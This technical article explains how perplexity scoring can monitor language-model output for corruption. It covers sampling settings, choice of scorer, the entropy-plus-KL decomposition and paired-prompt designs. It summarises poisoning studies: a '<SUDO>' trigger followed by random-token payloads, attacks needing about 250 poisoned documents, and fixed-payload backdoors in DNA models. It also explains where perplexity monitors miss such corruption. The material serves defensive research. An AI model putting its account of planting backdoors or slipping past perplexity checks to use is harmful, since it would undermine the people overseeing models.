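# Using perplexity to detect degenerate or corrupt text from a language model

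## What the check does and the terms it uses

Perplexity measures how predictable a piece of text is to a language model. Researchers mostly use it to compare models, preferring the one that assigns more probability to text that people wrote. It can also be used to check what a model writes. A model that used to produce readable text can start to produce nonsense, repeat one phrase, or write text quite unlike its training data. Possible causes include harmful examples planted in that data (data poisoning), damage from further training or from a direct edit to the model's internal numbers, and a fault in the software that runs it. Reading the output would reveal much of this, but people can read only a small fraction of it. So an operator has the model generate text, some from chosen prompts and some from no prompt at all, and a scoring model assigns each piece a probability. A person then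 reads the pieces whose scores are unusually high or low.

The *monitored model* is the model under suspicion. The *scorer* is the model that assigns the probabilities. It may be the monitored model, a clean copy of it, or a different model. The *clean reference* is either a frozen copy of the monitored model from before any suspected corruption or a stored set of that copy's outputs.

### How a model generates text

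A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a score called a logit for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that sum to 1. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example with the opening "So long and thanks for" and a vocabulary of only four words. Logits of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 become probabilities of 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the", 0.15 for "your" and 0.08 for "that". To generate text, the software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again. It stops at a length limit or when it draws a special end token.

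Drawing from the whole distribution works badly in practice. A real vocabulary has tens of thousands of unlikely tokens, and their small probabilities add up to enough that odd ones keep turning up. Always taking the most probable token is no good either, since the text comes out generic and often repetitive. Operators therefore adjust the draw:

- Temperature divides every logit before the softmax, so a value below 1 shifts probability towards the leading tokens: at 0.5 the share of "all" rises from 0.44 to 0.59, and at 0.1 it reaches 0.95.
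- Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens and rescales them to sum to 1, so k = 2 would leave "all" at about 0.57 and "the" at about 0.43.
- Top-p or nucleus sampling, which Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) proposed in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, keeps the smallest set of leading tokens whose probabilities reach a total of p, so p = 0.9 would keep "all", "the" and "your" here and perhaps hundreds of tokens at the next step.

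### Perplexity

Scoring runs the same machinery without the random draw. The scorer reads a finished text and, at each position, computes the probability it would have given to the token that actually comes next. For a text of $n$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_n$, the perplexity is

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})\right)$$

that is, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. Suppose a text has three tokens and the scorer gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. In base-2 logarithms these cost 1, 2 and 3 bits. The average is 2 bits, and the perplexity is 2² = 4. (Natural logarithms give the same answer, so long as the exponential uses the same base.) A perplexity of 4 means that the text was, on average, as hard to predict as the roll of a fair four-sided die.

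One improbable token can sharply raise the perplexity of a short text. If three tokens average 2 bits of surprisal each, adding a fourth with probability 1/1024, or 10 bits, raises the average to 4 bits and the perplexity from 4 to 16.

The formula relies on a few conventions that a monitor has to hold constant. For a collection of texts, *Open CDLM* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides the total negative log-probability by the total number of scored tokens instead of averaging the perplexities of the separate texts. Two texts of equal length with perplexities of 4 and 16, for example, have a pooled perplexity of 8 but an average perplexity of 10. Perplexity also depends on how the scorer splits text into tokens, so Jurafsky and Martin advise comparing only models that share a tokenizer.

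Perplexity also depends on how much context the scorer has. A scorer can read only a limited number of tokens at once, so longer texts have to be scored in pieces. Hugging Face's guide *Perplexity of fixed-length models* compares two ways of doing this, using the 2019 model GPT-2 Large on one standard text collection. Separate blocks of 1,024 tokens give a perplexity of 19.44. Overlapping blocks, which leave more preceding text in view at each prediction, give 16.44. The model and text are the same in both runs, but a careless monitor could mistake the lower score for an improvement.

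### Held-out perplexity and output perplexity

Most writing about perplexity concerns *held-out perplexity*, a model's perplexity on human text it did not see in training. It is used to compare models on the same text, and lower is better because it means the model assigns more probability to that text.

*Output perplexity* reverses the roles. Now the monitored model supplies the text and the scorer supplies the probabilities. Many papers call this generative perplexity, or gen-PPL, and a large part of that literature concerns diffusion language models, which fill in many positions of a text at once where an ordinary model writes from left to right. Their exact held-out perplexity is generally too hard to compute, as Franca and Tong (2026) explain in *Hacking Generative Perplexity*, so researchers score samples instead, typically with GPT-2 Large. For $N$ samples of $n$ tokens each, *Generalized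 Discrete Diffusion from Snapshots* (2026) gives the formula as

$$\text{Gen-PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{Nn}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \ln p_{\text{scorer}}\left(x^{(i)}_j \mid x^{(i)}_1, \dots, x^{(i)}_{j-1}\right)\right)$$

The calculation is the same as before, but its interpretation is very different because a lower score is not necessarily better. Up to a point, text that the scorer can predict tends to be fluent. But Franca and Tong show that a generator gets the lowest possible score by always producing the scorer's single most probable sequence, since the score falls as the generator's own entropy (the unpredictability of its output) or its distance from the scorer decreases. Holtzman and colleagues had already argued in 2019 that good generated text should have a perplexity close to that of human text, and that a model can easily go below this. The target for monitoring is narrower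 still, since the score should match the clean reference's usual value, whatever that is.

*MIXCE* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) compares scoring a model's output to having people rate it, and points out that a model that always wrote the same few excellent texts could still get high ratings. Held-out perplexity would reveal this problem immediately, because the model would assign almost no probability to anything else people write.

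Held-out perplexity tests the distribution that a model defines, which is partly why it isn't enough on its own. Jiang and colleagues separate this from the distribution that the model's sampler produces, which also depends on temperature, stopping rules and how the software selects tokens. A fault in sampling can ruin the output without changing held-out perplexity, whereas output perplexity is at least measured on the text that users get.

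### Four ways output goes wrong

*Gibberish* is text with no readable meaning, such as random tokens or characters. It tends to raise output perplexity, sometimes enormously. If a fault replaced every token with a uniform random draw from a vocabulary of 50,000, the expected perplexity under any scorer with that vocabulary would be at least 50,000, because the scorer's probabilities must sum to 1, so giving some tokens a higher probability means giving others a lower one.

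A *repetition loop* is output that repeats the same tokens or phrases without progress. Loops tend to lower perplexity because the next token is close to certain after a few repetitions, and a token with probability near 1 adds almost 0 bits to the total. If nine near-certain tokens follow the three in the worked example, the total is still about 6 bits but is now spread over 12 tokens, so the perplexity drops from 4 to about 1.4. Anyone who assumes that lower perplexity means better text would mistake the loop for an improvement.

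*Loss of variety*, often called mode collapse, occurs when separate samples become alike or identical, even if each reads well. Detecting it requires comparing samples with each other, because no single sample shows it. Perplexity tends to fall here too, since a model that produces only a few texts usually produces probable ones, but it may hardly change. For example, 500 copies of an ordinary text have the same average perplexity as one copy. *Simple Diffusion Language Models Are More Effective Few-Step Generators Than Reported* (2026) points out that any measure that grades samples one at a time and then averages the grades has this weakness, because it does not penalize copying the best-graded sample.

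The last failure is fluent text with changed content. The samples still differ from one another, but the model now recommends the wrong dose or inserts a company's name into its advice. Perplexity tends to stay about the same. Even if a clean copy of the model gives the wrong word a very low probability, the average barely changes. In a 300-token answer with a perplexity of 16, adding 10 bits to one token's surprisal raises the perplexity to about 16.4, a change much smaller than the ordinary variation between samples. There is also no reason to expect a scorer's probabilities to closely match what is true. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows a related problem in choosing between models, where a confident but wrong model can get a better perplexity than a less confident but more accurate one.

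An alarm that goes off only when perplexity rises would therefore catch much gibberish and miss most of the rest.

### The procedure

1. Fix the prompts and the sampling settings. The operator chooses a set of prompts, records the temperature, top-k, top-p, maximum length and number of samples, and then leaves them alone. Small changes matter more than one might guess. Pynadath, Shi and Zhang (2026), in *Generative Frontiers*, show three diffusion models trading places in a ranking by output perplexity as their temperatures move between 0.875 and 1.0, with no retraining of any of them and no obviously degenerate text.

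2. Generate both kinds of sample. A *conditioned continuation* is the text that the monitored model writes after a prompt. An *unconditioned sample* starts from a start token alone: the software places that token first and then draws one token after another until the end token comes up, as *On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators* (2022) describes. Models tuned to follow instructions may need a stand-in. Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*, gave untuned models an empty string and tuned ones a neutral instruction such as "Generate a text".

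3. Score both kinds, and keep the results apart. For a continuation, the scorer reads the prompt as context, but only the generated tokens enter the average. Otherwise a long, ordinary prompt would dilute whatever came after it. The operator should keep each sample's score as well as the pooled figure, since one ruined sample in several hundred can disappear into the pool.

4. Compare the scores with those of the clean reference, using the same prompts, settings and scorer. No perplexity is normal for every model. *You've Changed* (2025), which detects changes in a model by comparing its outputs over time, scored text from two of OpenAI's older models with GPT-2 and found mean perplexities of about 24 for text-ada-001 and 5.8 for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. Nothing was wrong with either. The comparison should look for shifts in both directions.

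5. Inspect what the comparison flags. An unusual score gives no cause. A high one may come from gibberish, or from poetry, source code or a language that the scorer handles badly; a low one may come from a loop, or from a licence notice that the scorer has met a thousand times. Someone has to read the text, and simple counts of repeated phrases and duplicate samples help with the sorting.

### Why the check uses prompts and also does without them

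Some corruption appears only in particular contexts. A poisoned model can write normally until its prompt contains a *trigger*, a string that sets off the bad behaviour, and an edit to a model may damage the output only on questions related to the edited fact. Text sampled without a prompt will seldom show such corruption. Prompts can expose it, but only if the operator includes the right ones.

Prompts have the opposite drawback of steering what the model writes. Davydov and colleagues had small open models continue passages from 1,210 human documents and also write without a prompt. The unprompted text stayed closer to the models' training data, which the researchers attributed to prompts narrowing the range of topics. Unprompted samples in this sense show the model's defaults, and they can reveal a shift in those defaults even when nobody knows what to ask about.

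Working models can differ distinctively in what they write about when given no topic. In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, Kwon and Zou (2026) gave 16 open models short neutral openings such as "Actually," and removed the chat template, the hidden formatting that marks the user's and assistant's turns. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models wrote about programming 27.1% of the time and mathematics 24.6%, while Meta's Llama models turned most often to literature. With the template restored, the models often asked what the user wanted. Nobody had corrupted these models, but all four families in the study sometimes fell into repetition, including in 1.9% of DeepSeek samples and 10.3% of Qwen samples, so a monitor that treated every loop as a sign of tampering would have raised false alarms for every family.

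## Which model scores the text, and what the score adds together

The procedure does not specify which model scores the text. That choice determines which kinds of corruption can affect the score, and it depends partly on what the user has access to. Some scorers require the monitored model's probabilities or an old copy of its weights, while others require only the text.

### The monitored model as its own scorer

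Self-scoring takes almost no extra computation, because the monitored model has already computed a probability for every token it wrote and the software only has to record it. Outside customers can often do this too, since most commercial interfaces return probabilities for the few most likely tokens at each step (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, *ConfGuard*, 2025).

Corruption in a model's weights changes the probabilities it assigns as well as the text it writes. If further training has made a model write nonsense, the model will usually give that nonsense a high probability, so the perplexity it computes for its own text will look normal. *A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems* (2025) gives this as one reason not to treat perplexity as a measure of accuracy.

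Wang and colleagues studied an extreme case, models with a backdoor, which produce an attacker's chosen text whenever a trigger appears. Suppose 10% of 10,000 training examples contain the attacker's text and training passes over the set three times. The model then sees the planted text 3,000 times and each ordinary example only three times, so it memorises the planted text and later produces it with near certainty. Their detector therefore raises an alarm when more than ten tokens in a row each have a probability above 0.99. Ten such tokens add less than 0.15 bits to the total, so a check for high self-scored perplexity would miss them.

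Self-scoring is more useful when the fault lies outside the weights. If the serving software picks the wrong tokens from a healthy distribution, the model assigns those tokens low probabilities and the perplexity rises.

### A frozen clean copy

The operator can score the same text with a clean copy of the model, saved before the corruption, so the corruption cannot affect the copy's probabilities. This requires the old weights, the memory to run them and one extra pass over each finished text. A customer who rents the model through an interface normally has none of these. Because the two models share a tokenizer, the operator can compare their probabilities at every token.

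*CleanGen* (2024), a defence against backdoors, uses such a comparison while the text is still being written. For each token $x_t$ it computes the ratio

$$s_t = \frac{p_{\text{monitored}}(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})}{p_{\text{reference}}(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})}$$

and if the ratio reaches a set threshold, it discards the token and lets the reference model choose another. A single wrong word, which barely moves an average, can stand out here. If the monitored model gives a wrong dose a probability of 0.9 and the clean copy gives it 0.001, the ratio is 900.

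Comparing scores token by token can also suggest what further training changed. *Diff Mining* (2026) runs a model and its earlier version over the same texts and lists the tokens whose scores rose most often after further training. In one run, an AI agent given such a list and ten questions to ask the models concluded that the training was for medication advice.

A frozen copy of the model is clean only if the operator made it before the poisoning. Otherwise both models carry the same corruption and the ratio stays near 1. *CleanGen* tries to avoid this by using a different, less capable reference model that presumably was not poisoned in the same attack. Wang and colleagues object that a clean model with the same vocabulary is hard to find in practice. A different reference model also scores text differently for reasons unrelated to poisoning, so the normal ratio is no longer 1 and the operator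 has to measure it.

### An outside model

An outside scorer needs only the text, and it can still detect a difference between models. *You've Changed* used GPT-2 to measure the perplexity of thousands of generated texts, then compared the distributions using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. Two batches from gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct differed by 0.008, well within the range expected by chance. Batches from that model and the related text-davinci-003 differed by 0.365, far outside that range. A lightly corrupted version of one model would probably differ less from the original than these two separate models did from each other.

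GPT-2 Large became the usual scorer because, as Pynadath and colleagues explain, researchers train small diffusion models on OpenWebText, a public imitation of the web pages on which OpenAI trained GPT-2. GPT-2 is therefore a reasonable stand-in for those models' training data. That reasoning doesn't apply to a current assistant that writes code, answers in forty languages and discusses events after 2019.

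A scoring model's perplexity also depends on how closely a text resembles the model's own output. Kornhardt, Piening and colleagues (2026), in *SOL*, used GPT-2 Large to score unprompted text from all four sizes of GPT-2. Perplexity was 12.5 for text from Small, 11.4 for Medium, 7.5 for Large itself, and 8.5 for XL, which is larger and more capable. A monitor that used GPT-2 Large as its scorer would have recorded an upgrade from Large to XL as a deterioration.

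Perplexity also depends on the text's language and subject. *Luminol-AIDetect* (2026), a method for recognising machine-written text, worked less well on multilingual text with GPT-2 as the scorer than with GPT-Neo, which was trained on more data, less centred on English. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) found that a newer scorer, Qwen3-8B, gave machine-written passages a lower mean perplexity than human ones in all 12 collections tested. The mean for human passages ranged from 7.56 in a medical collection to 32.81 in a collection of arguments, a much wider spread than the gap between human and machine text within any one collection. The prompts therefore have to stay fixed, and human writing makes a poor baseline for a model's output.

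Scores from different scorers can't be compared directly, so switching scorers makes new scores incomparable with earlier ones. *Ask a Local* (2025), which compares several models' perplexities to find false statements in answers, partly solves this. It rescales each model's word perplexities so that those in the question have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then applies the same rescaling to the answer. It leaves up to five opening tokens out of the calculation, since the first few tokens of a text tend to score high whatever they are. The method doesn't work for unconditioned samples, which have no question from which to calculate the mean and standard deviation.

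### What output perplexity adds together

All three scorers share a deeper problem, which comes from what the average contains. Let $G(x)$ be the probability that the generator, meaning the monitored model together with its sampler, produces the complete text $x$, and let $R(x)$ be the probability that the scorer assigns to it. The expected negative log-probability is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim G}[-\log R(x)] = \sum_x G(x)\,\bigl(-\log R(x)\bigr)$$

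Adding and subtracting $\log G(x)$ inside the sum splits it in two:

$$\sum_x G(x)\,\bigl(-\log G(x)\bigr) + \sum_x G(x) \log \frac{G(x)}{R(x)} = H(G) + \mathrm{KL}(G \,\|\, R)$$

The first term, $H(G)$, is the generator's entropy. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the log-ratio of the two models' probabilities averaged over text the generator wrote. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. For texts of $n$ tokens, dividing the sum by $n$ and taking the exponential gives the output perplexity.

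Held-out perplexity splits in the same way, except that the model under test scores the text instead of producing it. If $P$ is the distribution of human text and $M$ is the model, the expected negative log-probability is $H(P) + \mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, M)$. The entropy $H(P)$ depends only on the data, so a lower score for another model on the same data can only mean that $M$ is closer to $P$. In output perplexity, both terms depend on the model under test, so a lower score alone doesn't show whether the model's output has moved closer to the scorer's distribution or become less varied.

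Small changes in entropy can change perplexity substantially. Pynadath and colleagues show that if the divergence stays the same and the entropy falls by $\delta$ nats per token, output perplexity falls by a factor of $e^\delta$. A drop of 0.1 nats lowers perplexity by about 10%, and a drop of 0.7 nats lowers it by about half. *MAUVE* (2021), which introduced a measure of the gap between human and machine text, shows that two sources of text must have equal entropy for the difference in their perplexities to depend only on their divergences, and there is no reason to expect corrupt and clean text to have equal entropy.

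The identity also explains why self-scoring is weak. When a model samples from its full distribution and scores its own samples, $R$ equals $G$, so the divergence is zero and only the entropy remains. Self-scored perplexity therefore can't detect a change in what the model writes unless the model's certainty also changes.

### Why the lowest score goes to a collapsed model

Let $x^*$ be the text to which the scorer gives the highest probability. Every text scores at least $-\log R(x^*)$, so no generator can average lower than one that always writes $x^*$. A generator that reproduced the scorer's distribution $R$ perfectly would average $H(R)$, which is higher unless the scorer gives every text the same probability.

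A generator can also improve its score by collapsing only partly. Franca and Tong start with a perfect copy of the scorer and replace a growing share of its output with $x^*$. The expected negative log-probability falls linearly as that share grows, so every step towards collapse improves the score. They also built untrained samplers that exploit this. Kornhardt and colleagues ran a version of the experiment on real samples, replacing a growing share of them with copies of a single text. Output perplexity improved, while the average variety of tokens within each text stayed the same.

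Adding a second score for each text, such as that measure of token variety, doesn't solve the problem. *Simple Diffusion Language Models Are More Effective Few-Step Generators Than Reported* proves that a generator with at most two distinct outputs can achieve any optimal trade-off between two such scores. Each text is a point on a plane whose axes are the two scores, and a generator's average is a weighted mean of those points. The best averages lie on the edge of the region that all such averages fill, and every position on that edge is either a single text's point or a weighted mean of two.

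A stronger scorer doesn't solve this problem either. The same study rescored the output of two diffusion models, MDLM and DiDi-Instruct, with GPT-2 Large and the much newer Qwen3-8B-Base. The two sets of scores had a rank correlation of 0.98, and both gave DiDi-Instruct lower perplexity in all eight comparisons, by factors of 1.5 to 4.7. But an AI judge that read the outputs in groups rated MDLM's quality higher in seven comparisons and equal in one, and rated its outputs more varied in all eight. DiDi-Instruct often repeated chunks of sensible sentences.

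### A three-token example

Suppose every text consists of one token, and the scorer $R$ gives the three possible tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. They cost 1, 2 and 2 bits. Four generators then score as follows:

| Generator | Probabilities | $H(G)$ in bits | $\mathrm{KL}(G \,\|\, R)$ in bits | Sum | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful copy of $R$ | 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 2.83 |
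| Always the first token | 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2.00 |
| Never the third token | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.83 |
| Never the first token | 0, 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4.00 |

The generator that always emits the first token gets the best score. The generator that never emits the third token scores the same as the faithful copy, because its entropy is half a bit lower and its divergence from $R$ is half a bit higher. If $R$ were a clean copy of the monitored model, an operator watching perplexity would see no change when the third token disappeared. The generators that always and never emit the first token both diverge from $R$ by 1 bit, but the first has half the perplexity of the second.

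### Isolating the divergence

The KL column sorts these cases correctly, and an ordinary left-to-right model provides what is needed to estimate it. The operator samples $N$ texts from the monitored model, records the log-probability with which the model drew each one, scores the same texts with the clean copy and averages the difference:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{KL}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(\log G(x^{(i)}) - \log R(x^{(i)})\bigr)$$

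Each log-probability is a sum over tokens, so the software can compute the difference for each token and add up the results. Reinforcement learning uses the same quantity as a penalty to keep a model close to the model it started from. The difference can be negative for an individual text, but the average over texts approaches the true divergence as the sample grows.

This works only if $\log G$ comes from the distribution that the software sampled from, after temperature and truncation. If the monitored model is identical to $R$ in the example and a top-k setting of 2 removes the third token, the sampling probabilities are 2/3, 1/3 and 0, and the divergence is 0.415 bits. If the operator records the model's raw probabilities instead, every difference is zero and the truncation goes undetected. The same error can also produce a negative average, which is impossible for a KL divergence. For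 example, if the raw probabilities are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 and the sampler always takes the most likely token, the average is −0.32 bits.

It is easy to confuse log-probabilities from before temperature and penalties are applied with those from after. According to its *v1 guide*, vLLM, an open-source program for running language models, returns the earlier values by default, and the operator has to change a setting to get the processed ones. Similar mistakes occur in reinforcement learning, where training software also needs the true sampling probabilities. *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR* (2026) surveyed training software and published training recipes, and found that 7 of the 55 that disclosed their sampler did not correct for the mismatch.

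Truncating the clean copy as well creates a different problem. Top-p sampling gives tokens outside the leading set a probability of exactly zero, so the log-ratio is infinite if the monitored model draws a token that the clean copy's own truncation would exclude. *Stale but Stable* (2026) describes a fix for the equivalent problem in reinforcement learning: recording which tokens the sampler allowed at each step and renormalizing the second model's probabilities over only those tokens. Its own experiments use a simpler method, sampling at temperature 1 with no truncation.

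For monitoring, the simple route gives a clean comparison of the two sets of weights, but on text that users never receive. The operator can instead keep the deployed settings for the monitored model and leave the clean copy untruncated. The log-ratio is then normally above zero (0.415 bits in the example just given), and the operator can measure this baseline before suspecting any corruption.

The log-ratio may not be exactly zero even when both models have identical weights. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) notes that separate training and generation programs can compute different token probabilities from the same weights because their numerical methods differ. Running both models through the same software avoids most of this discrepancy.

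### What the log-ratio misses

The divergence is an average over text the monitored model wrote, so text it has stopped writing contributes nothing directly. Suppose the clean copy produces some outcome with probability 0.01, and the monitored model never produces it but keeps the relative probabilities of all other outcomes the same. Each remaining outcome is then 1/0.99 times as likely as under the clean copy, so every log-ratio is $\log_2(1/0.99)$, or 0.0145 bits. If each outcome is a 300-token answer, that is about 0.00005 bits per token, which numerical noise could easily hide.

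New behaviour raises the divergence much more than lost behaviour does. If the monitored model writes a new text 1% of the time, and the clean copy gives that text a probability of $2^{-100}$ (ten tokens at roughly one in a thousand each), the divergence rises by about 0.92 bits per text. That is more than sixty times the rise from losing an equally common behaviour. The operator needs enough samples to catch at least one of the new texts.

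Reversing the comparison, so that the monitored model scores new or stored text from the clean copy, makes lost behaviour easier to see. This is held-out perplexity with the clean copy in place of human writers, and the entropy term is again fixed because the source of the text doesn't change. If the monitored model has cut the probability of the 1% outcome to one in a million, the reversed divergence is about 0.12 bits, eight times the forward divergence of 0.0145 bits. The reversed comparison would not reveal an outcome that only the sampler has removed.

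These log-ratios are all hard to compute for diffusion language models, which cannot easily supply $\log G$. Such a model can reach the same finished text through many sequences of intermediate steps, and the text's probability is a sum over all of them. Franca and Tong note that the number of sequences grows exponentially with the length of the text and the number of steps. Some diffusion models offer a bound on the probability, but its tightness varies between model families. Many recent models also take their own previous prediction as an input, and Kornhardt and colleagues point out that this input cannot be recovered from a finished text.

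Estimating $H(G)$ from samples and subtracting it does not work for diffusion models or for any service that returns only text. In a batch of 1,024 long samples, practically every text is different, so the simplest estimate of the entropy is $\log_2 1024$, or 10 bits per text, whether the model can write a billion different texts or a trillion.

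## Conditioned continuations: comparing outputs across prompts

An output perplexity of 30 means little on its own, because a healthy model continuing a legal contract and a damaged one continuing a nursery rhyme might both score 30. Researchers who use perplexity to look for corruption therefore compare two continuations of the same prompt. They either run one model with and without the suspected cause of the corruption, or run both the suspect model and a clean one.

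### What pairing removes

Some prompts have much more predictable continuations than others. Suppose the log-perplexity of a clean continuation of prompt $i$ is $a_i + e_i$, where $a_i$ is the difficulty of the prompt and $e_i$ is the luck of the random draw. If corruption adds $\delta$, the corrupt continuation scores $a_i + \delta + e_i'$, and the difference between the two is

$$d_i = \delta + e_i' - e_i$$

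The prompt's difficulty cancels when the clean and suspect batches use the same prompts. If each batch had its own set of $n$ prompts, the difference between the two averages would have a variance of $2(\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_e^2)/n$, where $\sigma_a$ and $\sigma_e$ are the standard deviations of difficulty and luck. Pairing reduces this to $2\sigma_e^2/n$. If $\sigma_a$ is 0.6 and $\sigma_e$ is 0.2, an operator without pairs needs ten times as many prompts for the same precision.

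Pairing also gives a difference for each prompt, so the operator can see whether the corruption shifts every continuation slightly or ruins a few.

Adding a suspected trigger to a prompt has a side effect, however. Triggers are usually odd strings, and an odd string can disturb a healthy model too. The fuller design therefore uses four batches, from the suspect and clean models with and without the trigger. If $\bar{y}$ is the average log-perplexity of a batch, the effect of the backdoor is

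$$(\bar{y}_{\text{suspect, trigger}} - \bar{y}_{\text{suspect, plain}}) - (\bar{y}_{\text{clean, trigger}} - \bar{y}_{\text{clean, plain}})$$

### Scoring with the prompt in view

Including the prompt's tokens in the average can hide a corrupt continuation. If a 900-token prompt has a perplexity of 10 and the model follows it with 100 tokens of gibberish at a perplexity of 1,000, the whole text has a perplexity of only 15.8.

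*One Token Away from Collapse* (Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi et al., 2026) calculates $\text{PPL}(r \mid q)$, the perplexity of an answer $r$ with the question $q$ added to the context of every token. Comparing this with the perplexity of $r$ alone shows how much the question helps the scorer predict the answer. Adding the question usually makes a relevant answer more predictable, but not a fluent essay on the wrong subject, which would look normal if scored alone. Even with the question included, most of the essay's extra surprisal falls on its first few tokens, because the later tokens are predictable from the earlier ones.

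The prompt can also make bad output look more predictable. If a model copies its prompt word for word, the copy will have a perplexity close to 1 when scored with the prompt, but a perplexity typical of ordinary English when scored alone. Recording both scores takes one more pass and distinguishes copied text from text that is predictable even without the prompt.

### The gibberish backdoor

The standard experiment comes from Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*. They trained models of 604 million to 7 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. The poisoned documents imitated chats in which the user's message contained a trigger and the assistant replied with random Unicode characters, different in every document. They then turned the models into chatbots in the usual way, by training them on example answers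 and then on pairs of better and worse answers. They call the attack denial of service, and suggest that a website owner could use it to stop chatbots from using the site's pages.

The researchers took prompts from a public set of instructions and generated responses with and without the trigger. A separate model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, scored the responses. Any response with a perplexity above 100 counted as gibberish, meaning that the geometric mean of the probabilities the scorer gave its tokens was below 1%. Up to 100% of the poisoned models' responses were gibberish when the prompt contained the trigger, but without it, perplexity did not distinguish the poisoned models from clean ones. The published comparison uses the share of responses above 100, so it would not show a small shift among readable responses. Even so, an operator who tested these models on ordinary prompts with the same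 cut-off would have passed them all.

Poisoning 0.01% of the data worked about as well as 0.1%, and the effect was still clear at 0.001%.

In another attack in the same study, Zhang and colleagues tried to plant a trigger that would make the chatbots comply with harmful requests. The attack failed, with no consistent increase in responses that a safety classifier labeled unsafe, but the models often wrote incoherent text when the trigger was present. A paired perplexity test might well have detected this backdoor even though the safety test did not.

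### How many poisoned documents it takes

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) repeated the gibberish attack to find out whether larger models need more poisoned documents. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest was trained on 260 billion tokens. Each model's training data contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. The researchers also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of data. They trained three models for each of the 24 combinations, or 72 in total.

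Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger `<SUDO>` and then 400 to 900 tokens drawn at random from a large vocabulary. At intervals during training, the researchers had each model continue 300 held-out texts at temperature 1, both with and without the trigger at the end. They subtracted the average perplexity of the continuations without the trigger from the average with it, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack because the text had visibly degraded by that point.

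With 250 poisoned documents, models of every size finished training with a rise in perplexity above 200, while the attack failed at every size with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens for the 13-billion-parameter model and 0.0035% for the smallest, so the attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the data.

The AI company Anthropic, which took part in the study, published charts of average perplexity with and without the trigger. For the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models, perplexity without the trigger stayed below about 30 throughout training. With the trigger, it stayed low until the models had seen roughly 100 to 125 poisoned documents, then climbed to between 450 and 600. In the runs with 500 poisoned documents, it then fluctuated between about 340 and 620 as the models saw more of them. Once the backdoor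 works, the exact size of the rise in perplexity is therefore a poor measure of how thoroughly the model has learned it.

The charts for the smallest models show why the trigger needs its own control. Perplexity with the trigger started at about 200 to 350, when these models had seen little or no poison, then fell to between 50 and 100 before rising again when the backdoor started working. Perplexity without the trigger stayed at about 25 to 50. An early reading would therefore have exceeded the cut-off of 50 even though the model had no working backdoor. A barely trained model probably handles a strange string at the end of its prompt poorly, in which case a clean model at the same stage of training would probably have shown the same gap.

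### What the two cut-offs measure

Zhang and colleagues apply their threshold of 100 to each response and report the share above it, while Souly and colleagues apply their threshold of 50 to a difference between averages. Suppose 300 continuations normally have a perplexity of 20. If all of them rise to 70, the average rises by 50 and no response exceeds 100. If 15 of them rise to 1,020 and the others stay at 20, the average also rises by 50, but 5% of responses exceed 100. An operator who keeps the individual scores can tell these cases apart. Neither threshold is a general standard, so operators have to set their own cut-offs from clean runs.

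Another obstacle to reusing the figure of 50 is that Souly and colleagues do not say, in the main text or the appendices, which model scored the continuations. Anthropic's account describes perplexity as the likelihood of each generated token in the model's output, which would fit a model scoring its own text but doesn't confirm it.

The results make sense under either reading. If each model scored its own text, the rise in perplexity reflects entropy alone, because the model's next-token distribution became much flatter after the trigger, as expected of a model that has learned to imitate random tokens. If an outside model did the scoring, the rise also includes the divergence between the two models, so the same continuations could give quite different perplexities in the two cases.

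### A backdoor that lowers perplexity

Self-scoring produces the opposite result when the planted text is fixed. In *Poisoning the Genome*, Koilakos, Mouratidis and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) poisoned models that write DNA. One was a 100-million-parameter version of Evo 2, which treats each of the four DNA bases as a token. The researchers planted three triggers, each a short DNA sequence followed by a fixed payload. Two payloads were the base A repeated 1,000 times, and the third was a 20-base sequence repeated to fill 2,000 bases.

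For each trigger, the clean and poisoned models received the same 115 prompts under the same sampling settings. Fifty prompts were real DNA, 50 were real DNA ending in the trigger, and 15 were the trigger alone. Each model scored the sequence it had generated. After a trigger, the clean model's mean perplexity over the generated bases was between 3.1 and 3.4, and the poisoned model's was about 1.01. When the prompt was real DNA without a trigger, the two models' perplexities were almost the same.

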